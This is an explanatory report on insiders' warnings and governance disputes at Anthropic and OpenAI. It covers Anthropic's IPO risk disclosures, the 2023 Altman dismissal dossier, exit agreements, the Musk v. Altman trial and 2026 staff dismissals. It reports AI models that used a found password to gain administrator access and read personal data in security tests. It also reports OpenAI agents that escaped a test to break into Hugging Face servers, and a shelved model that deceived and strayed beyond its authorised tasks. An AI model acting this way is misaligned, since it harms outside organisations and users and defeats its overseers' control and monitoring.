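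Anthropic (2026) announced its filing on 26 October. The filing's risk factors run to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's did when it went public, according to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One had used a password it found to get administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

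Several of the warnings resemble what worried employees have said. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic told investors that its models' abilities could "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. It also warned that the models were getting better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result", as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

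Anthropic acknowledged that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization". That is more than most companies would admit, but it doesn't describe a disagreement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so the phrase could refer to him as easily as to a critic. Investors cannot learn from it how many researchers think Anthropic should slow down, or whether any of them opposed releasing a particular model. A month later, Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) described tensions inside the company and a bitter split with the safety movement that had helped create it.

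Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Mills called it unusually candid. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Both have a point, because Anthropic warned of far worse outcomes than companies normally do, but less bluntly than Hubinger had in September. Long warnings also protect the company by making it harder for investors to argue later that they weren't told. Anthropic's executives also have a financial reason to say less, since the filing lists the company's outspokenness on safety as a risk that could provoke "political backlash", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026).

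The filing supports Coxon's claim that Anthropic is pursuing self-improving AI in competition with others. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI improve the next generation of AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic also told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. The accusation that the company is acting irresponsibly is partly a moral judgment, which evidence about the technology cannot settle. Hubinger's estimate is unresolved, and ten years without a catastrophe would not refute it, since a risk of slightly more than 10% leaves almost a 90% chance that none occurs.

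## OpenAI, 2023 to 2024: the board's dossier, exit agreements and the trial record

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had no public shareholders in 2023 and published no list of risk factors. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had an unusual duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, would benefit humanity. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. One of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had compiled a 52-page dossier on Altman's conduct for the other three. Altman was back in the job within five days. The dossier's contents did not come out until 2025, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins.

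### Sutskever's dossier

Sutskever explained the dossier under oath on 1 October 2025, in a deposition that his lawyers had marked highly confidential. Extracts became public about a month later. On the dossier's first page, he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had already made similar accusations to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and at least one of them had asked for screenshots to support them. He sent the file by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

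Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible while most of the directors were friendly with Altman. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified at the trial that he had spent about a year collecting evidence. In his deposition, he said only that he had thought about the removal for a year.

Most of the evidence was second-hand. Nearly all the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not check it with that executive. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman. When asked why he had not spoken to the people named in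 the dossier, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him.

Little of the dossier was technical. The part that came closest concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of OpenAI's main model, which the company announced in November 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Under a heading beginning with "Lying", Sutskever wrote that Altman had misreported to Murati what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed that review. Sutskever never asked Kwon. By 2025 he could not say whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had been for or against it. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" for matters like this.

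The directors could therefore learn from the dossier what Murati believed, but not whether the people she described would have agreed. Sutskever had suggested several colleagues for the board to interview but did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

Sutskever had little to gain by saying this. He still owned part of OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, though he also runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. He and Toner were not close allies. In October 2023 she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. He thought this was barely appropriate for a director and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. Their agreement about Altman a few weeks later is therefore stronger evidence than if they had been close allies.

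### What the public heard in 2023 and 2024

The board announced, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that it had lost confidence in him (Fortune, 2024). More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Sutskever signed their letter and later said he regretted his part in the dismissal (Fortune, 2026). Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, though she had supplied much of their evidence. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman, reported that the directors felt unable to explain more without exposing Murati as their source.

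The board gave no explanation. Within days, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that researchers had warned the directors about a powerful discovery called Q* and that the warning had contributed to the dismissal. Many readers concluded that the board had seen something frightening in OpenAI's research. None of the directors' published testimony supports that story.

The new board hired WilmerHale, a law firm, to investigate. The firm's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of about 400 words. The firm found that the old board had fired Altman because of a "breakdown in trust", and that its decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also found that the directors had acted within their powers but without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".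 Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, said it had unanimously concluded that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were the right leaders.

WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement gave its real reason for dismissing Altman, a lack of candour. OpenAI's summary leaves out the incidents that made the directors doubt him, so readers can't tell whether any involved safety procedures. Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise, published six weeks earlier, included internal messages that let readers judge the company for themselves. WilmerHale may have been just as thorough, but readers have no way to check.

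### The exit agreements

OpenAI gave former employees a strong reason not to tell the public more. When they left, it asked them to sign a release in which they promised never to criticise the company or mention that promise. It told them they would lose their vested equity if they did not sign within 60 days.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which put most of his family's wealth at risk. Because he had not signed, he could discuss the agreement with journalists without breaking it.

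Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. On 22 May Piper published extracts from the documents, including incorporation papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. Altman approved the papers by signing them, but he may not have read those clauses. Kwon said that his team had noticed the problem about a month before Piper's first article, and he took the blame for not catching it earlier.

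On 23 May, six days after Piper's first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them. Readers needed no technical expertise to understand the documents, and every current employee with equity had a personal interest in whether OpenAI would cancel it.

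The evidence therefore supports the claim that departing employees risked losing vested equity. There is no evidence that OpenAI ever carried out the threat, though the threat alone could keep people quiet.

In July 2024 the Washington Post published a letter from whistleblowers complaining to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that the company's agreements had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up SEC rewards for useful tips. An SEC rule prohibits agreements that impede reports to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC does not appear to have ruled on the complaint.

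### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Both sides agree that he had criticised the company's security and shared a document with outsiders, but they dispute which of these led to his dismissal.

That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in 2023 he had written a memo calling OpenAI's defences against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". He was worried about the theft of training methods and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. He said he showed the memo to colleagues and, after a serious security incident, to a couple of directors, and that the personnel department then gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

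The document OpenAI treated as a leak contained ideas about safety and security precautions. Aschenbrenner had removed what he considered sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He said that when he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him he would have received only a warning for sharing the document if he had not written the security memo.

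OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. It disputed his description of its security. The newspaper had learned that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and read staff discussions of its technology, but did not get into the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI. The company believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

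OpenAI said it had dealt with that break-in before Aschenbrenner joined. He said the incident that made him write to the directors happened while he worked there. These may be different incidents, in which case OpenAI's answer doesn't address the one he raised. His claim about foreign spies remains unresolved because one break-in by an individual is weak evidence of how well the company could have resisted a government. The reason for his dismissal is also unresolved, and the best evidence would be the written warning and whatever OpenAI's managers wrote to each other before they dismissed him.

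The same kind of dispute returned in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust.

### Jan Leike and the GPT-4o tests

Jan Leike led the Superalignment team with Sutskever. Both left in May 2024, within days of the launch of GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

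Leike's charge was so broad that it is hard to assess, but a Washington Post investigation that July, carried by the Sun Journal, gave a specific example. OpenAI had adopted its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply them. Testers compressed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Most of those who complained expected the model to pass, but they were dismayed that the company had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

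A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough, though the schedule was tight. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In August it published its assessment of GPT-4o, rating the model medium risk, which was low enough for release under the framework. The employees were right that the tests were hurried and that the model would pass those for catastrophic risk. Their complaint was about later models, for which a week might not be enough to find something dangerous.

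### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI staff. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not enforce or make any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits.
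2. It will set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise such concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

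The first principle targeted contracts like OpenAI's. As a partial answer to the second, OpenAI could cite the anonymous hotline it had announced in March with the WilmerHale findings. But that hotline belonged to the company, and the signatories wanted one that also reached people outside it. In response to the letter, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

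Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to the fourth principle. He argued on X that releasing a frontier lab's confidential information can be dangerous even when the motive is good, and that the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose it whenever they saw fit. He also warned that colleagues would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they thought one of them might later go public. That would leave safety staff knowing less, contrary to what the signatories wanted.

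To limit the risk, the signatories had agreed that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should use an adequate anonymous process first once one existed. But an employee would still have to decide whether the process was adequate and whether it had failed. Aschenbrenner's case shows that honest judgements can differ widely. He thought he had removed everything sensitive from a document, but OpenAI still found a company secret in it. Achiam's argument is strongest against publishing technical details that would help someone steal or misuse a model. It is much weaker against telling the public that a review was skipped, because that would not help anyone steal a model.

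Achiam did not think staff should keep quiet in general. In October 2025, when he was OpenAI's head of mission alignment, he publicly criticised the company's legal demands on nonprofits that had opposed it, and acknowledged that he might be risking his career. He disclosed nothing confidential.

### What witnesses said in Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. He sought tens of billions of dollars in damages and wanted OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company reversed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI called the case an attempt to hobble a competitor of Musk's xAI. In his testimony, Altman denied stealing a charity and argued that only a for-profit structure could raise the money OpenAI needed, as Axios' *Altman and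 Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported.

Safety was a side issue at the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to let Musk's lawyers have an expert discuss the risk of human extinction. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," she told them, according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*. The former directors and employees testified because their experiences were relevant to whether OpenAI's leaders had been faithful to its mission.

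The jury watched video testimony from Toner and McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Toner cited concerns about his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, and said that two members of his own management team had brought concerns to the board. McCauley described repeated crises and, Piedmont Exedra reported, said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board that meets a few times a year gets most of its information from the chief executive. If directors can't rely on that information, they can't judge whether a model is safe to release, even if nobody has told them that any model is dangerous.

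Both Toner and Shivon Zilis, another former director, gave the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as an example. Zilis said the whole board had objected that it happened without any communication with them. Toner learned of it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes Business Insider. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her account alone would be weak evidence. But Toner had no such tie to Musk, and she had said publicly in May 2024 that OpenAI had not told the board in advance. Taylor replied then that he was disappointed she kept returning to the subject, and he cited WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal, but he did not say that the board had known about the launch.

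Murati's testimony was the most useful to both sides. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. This is the GPT-4 Turbo episode from the dossier. Hagey had reported in March 2025 that Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who said he had told Altman no such thing. Murati took part in the conversation with Altman, so her sworn account is much better evidence than Sutskever's version, but it doesn't independently confirm his because he got the story from her.

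Yet she also testified that her problem with Altman was not about safety but "about Sam creating chaos." She said he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. She had still wanted him to stay as chief executive and feared that OpenAI would fall apart without him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her view fits WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal did not arise from worries about product safety. But that finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because an executive's conflicting accounts, usually a management problem, become a safety problem when they concern whether a model needs a review.

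### The test in India

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had assessed it. She conceded that the model posed little risk.

People outside the two companies had seen signs of such tests. Fortune (2023) described a disturbing exchange between a user in India and Microsoft's chatbot, which called itself Sydney. The exchange took place in November 2022, months before a similar conversation made the front page of the New York Times. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". Readers could not have inferred from this that some users had been talking to an unreleased GPT-4, or that a safety board should have approved it first.

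Kokotajlo made that claim to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article came out, it acknowledged that a small number had used an early version of GPT-4 without the safety board's prior review. Altman had not told OpenAI's board about the tests, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account. The summary adds that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one.

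Campbell's concession weakens the case as evidence of danger, but not as evidence that a rule was broken. A company that reviews only the models it already believes are risky will miss the risky ones it wrongly believes are safe. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify about nonprofits, made a similar point about GPT-4 Turbo, saying that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without its safety review and falsely claiming that none was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume that this had happened, and Sutskever's deposition shows that the assumption was uncertain.

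Campbell also said that OpenAI had broken up her team and the Superalignment team in 2024. She could have moved to another job in the company, but left because she saw no opportunity to continue the work she wanted to do. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI products need enormous computing power, which Microsoft was supplying, but not that OpenAI necessarily needed it for its mission.

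### The verdict and the claims

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether Altman had misled the directors or whether OpenAI had skipped a safety review. It might not have decided those questions even if Musk had sued in time, since his claims were about a charity's money and purpose.

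The specific claims can still be compared with the evidence:

| Claim | First public | Later evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling its board | May 2024 | Two former directors said so under oath | Borne out |
| Leavers who did not sign could lose vested equity | May 2024 | OpenAI's own documents, and its withdrawal of the terms | Borne out |
| OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies | June 2024 | One known break-in, apparently by an individual | Unresolved |
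| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the safety review | June 2024 | Microsoft denied it, then acknowledged it | Borne out |
| OpenAI's agreements unlawfully restricted reports to regulators | July 2024 | No known ruling | Unresolved |
| OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests | July 2024 | A tester agreed that the timing was squeezed, but thought a week was enough | Borne out |
| Altman lied to Murati about the lawyers' view of GPT-4 Turbo | March 2025 | Murati swore that what he told her was wrong; his intention is unknown | Partly borne out |
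| The safety board approved only one of three GPT-4 enhancements | March 2025 | The safety board's records are not public | Unresolved |

Sutskever's accusation of a "consistent pattern of lying" is unresolved. Murati, Toner and McCauley all gave sworn evidence supporting it, but much of what the directors knew in 2023 came from Murati. Her description of Altman would fit someone who contradicts himself because he is disorganised or wants to please whoever is in the room as well as it fits deliberate deceit. It should be easier to establish whether the safety board ever reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, because its minutes would show this.

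## OpenAI in 2026: staff letters, outside investigators and three dismissals

OpenAI withdrew its exit terms in May 2024, so people who left later could criticise it without risking their vested shares. Some did, as did people leaving its rival Anthropic, but most explained why they were unhappy without giving outsiders much to check. Stronger evidence came in 2026 from two employees' emails to executives and from outside researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices.

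### Three resignations

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he told colleagues that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). In December 2025, WIRED reported on the message and on complaints from anonymous insiders that OpenAI had become wary of publishing work on job losses.

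Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that people expect the company to "take agency for the outcomes" because it also puts AI into the world. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work. Both sides could be right, since a growing research team can publish more papers and still hold back the unwelcome ones. eWeek mentions no specific study that OpenAI blocked. A list of studies the team began but never published would help settle the question.

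Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, announced her resignation from OpenAI in the New York Times in February 2026. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, to which users had confided an "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, Hitzig expected advertising revenue to give the company strong reasons to break its own rules. Her statement is the most testable of the three, because anyone can see whether an advertisement has a label, and researchers could compare ChatGPT's answers with and without advertising. But she was predicting what OpenAI would do rather than reporting something it had done, and she set no date.

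Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned the same week in a two-page, footnoted letter. He wrote of "interconnected crises" and of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". In the passages Tech Brew quotes, he names no model, test or decision. These passages are decent evidence that he was troubled, but almost no evidence about Anthropic's technology.

In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in early January. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI said it fired her over alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. Test results for those safeguards would show whether her concerns were justified, whatever the reason for her dismissal.

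### A statement that employers endorsed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that once AI systems automate AI research, progress might become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI progress. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

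OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so it is weak evidence of dissent. OpenAI employees who signed were agreeing with their employer, and junior researchers risked little by adding their names below the chief scientist's. The statement also did not ask any company to slow down. Two years earlier, "A Right to Warn" had asked companies to change how they treated their staff, and most signatories who still worked at a lab stayed anonymous.

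The same features make it good evidence of opinion, since people could sign openly and anyone could count the names. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening, when 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google DeepMind had signed. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, they made up 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their companies' employees. These percentages are minimums, because the staff numbers include people who do no technical work and some people who agreed may not have signed. By October the number at OpenAI had reached 394.

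The text was loose enough for people with quite different views to sign it, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how dangerous the signatories think AI is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either this year's security failures or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible but thought this was right, because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatures.

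In its endorsement, OpenAI placed any need to slow down "at some point in the future". Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, wrote in an individual comment that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or an indefinite ban on AI development, in the near future. Another OpenAI researcher who signed, Leo Gao, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". A third signatory from the company, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping. Carroll's and Gao's comments were closer to dissent than the statement itself, though neither researcher accused OpenAI of misdescribing a particular system.

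### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating what the agents had done.

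OpenAI had no legal duty to let the outside researchers in. They published a 91-page report in late August, which revealed that more agents had taken part in the attack than the public had known, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. The report also corrected a widespread misunderstanding of why the agents had attacked. The public would have had little chance of learning either fact without the researchers' access to internal records.

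METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the limits of the access. The researchers concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI was investigating the affair and planned to prevent another. The public has to rely mainly on the company for information about those matters. Employees' warnings from before July also fell outside the week the researchers concentrated on.

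Three people could not read everything in six days, so they used one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse thousands of pages of the agents' activity. They noticed no case of the model misleading them but were not confident they would have caught it.

OpenAI could redact METR's report. METR said in a published summary of the redactions that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report explicitly noted it. This arrangement protects secrets and warns readers about important gaps, but readers must trust METR's judgement of what is important. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, whereas Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM when it investigated Cruise.

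### The warnings that executives received

On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had added no security measures in response.

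OpenAI's own report on the break-in, published a month before the article, supports the warning. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI saw models escaping as early as late May and let the test continue. The employees' emails were therefore right about poor monitoring, though the passages published in the press contain no prediction of an attack on another company.

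Staff had complained of the same release-date pressure during GPT-4o's rushed testing in 2024. The models tested in 2026 did turn out to be dangerous.

The New York Times article also reported that outside researchers had found security flaws that let them read employees' internal messages and users' chats, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article. The researchers said that OpenAI had brushed them off at first. Employees said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the head of information security, made many of the daily decisions, while Sam Altman was not deeply involved. If so, a warning that reached Altman would still have needed Brockman or Stuckey to act on it.

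The emails took months to come out. Before they did, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of members of Congress in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August about recent security incidents at both companies. Both sent some information, but neither met the standard of transparency the members had requested, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the two employees' warnings. Unlike a subpoena, a letter from members of Congress lets a company choose what to include in its reply.

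OpenAI has since changed its monitoring. At the end of October, it announced that it had replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. This suggests that what the employees asked for was achievable. But the test was lenient, because OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

The day before the New York Times published the warnings, the public learned from the press that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was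 more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

OpenAI stopped this release because of internal tests, which is evidence against the broadest version of Jan Leike's 2024 charge that safety had taken a back seat to products. But this is only one decision, and OpenAI made it two months after the most embarrassing security failure in its history. It is also not known whether any employees wanted to release the model or whether the testers had to argue hard to stop it, so the episode shows that OpenAI acted on its staff's findings but not that there was a disagreement.

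The easiest way for outside researchers to check insiders' claims about GPT-6.1 Astra would be to test it for deception themselves. Because OpenAI shelved the model, they can't do that unless the company gives them access, so the claims about its behaviour rest on OpenAI and the newspaper's sources. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

### Three dismissals

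On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni also worked on. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI told the news agency AFP that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). OpenAI did not identify the information or explain what the three had done with it.

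All three had spoken publicly about AI's dangers in September. Balesni put the chance that AI could kill everyone at more than 10%, and Wang warned against speeding towards AI that improves itself. Korbak posted on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Tech Times UK found no reporting that linked these posts to the dismissals, and the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection. Hundreds of their colleagues had signed a public statement about similar risks.

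On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI had given them different reasons, and they answered them separately:

- **Korbak** was told in a meeting, and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter maintains that he tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood, and that the company was still developing its rules for the investigation while it was under way.
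- **Wang** was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she reported it to the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he consulted his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and understood that senior people supported the work.

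Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, also denied being the source for an article in The Information about a new design that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They argued that they had no motive, because the leak had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. They had heard rumours that someone had shared a memo meant for the board, but said that OpenAI had never raised this with them.

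OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

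According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had taken part in the investigation. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. They presumably mean without permission, because METR's investigators had to see confidential material to do their work.

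Because the messages were set to disappear, OpenAI can reasonably object that it can't check what its employees told an outsider, and the researchers can't produce the messages to clear their names. The deletion doesn't show that the messages contained secrets, since people also use such settings to prevent leaks, as Ilya Sutskever did with his dossier.

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the three people OpenAI had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted a promise that it would not dismiss people for sharing safety information. According to the letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and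 tool use for its most capable models. The members wanted the pause to last until independent oversight was in place. They set a 13 November deadline for answers to 11 sets of questions.

### Was talking to METR Korbak's job?

"Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote after the dismissal. There is little doubt that it was, since OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, Forlini confirms that Korbak was the technical contact, and OpenAI has not publicly denied it. But by Korbak's own account, OpenAI objected to how he had communicated. Someone whose job is to talk to an outside organisation can still break the rules by telling it something the company has not agreed to share, or by using a channel the company cannot inspect.

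It therefore matters which rules applied that summer. OpenAI describes its policies as clear, while the researchers say it was writing some of them during the investigation. The two sides could be describing different documents. A general policy might clearly forbid sending model designs to outsiders, even if nobody had yet decided whether an employee could discuss an unfinished finding with METR over Signal. The policies from July and August, with the dates of any changes, would show who is right. OpenAI could publish most of them without revealing anything about its models.

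### The case for binding everyone

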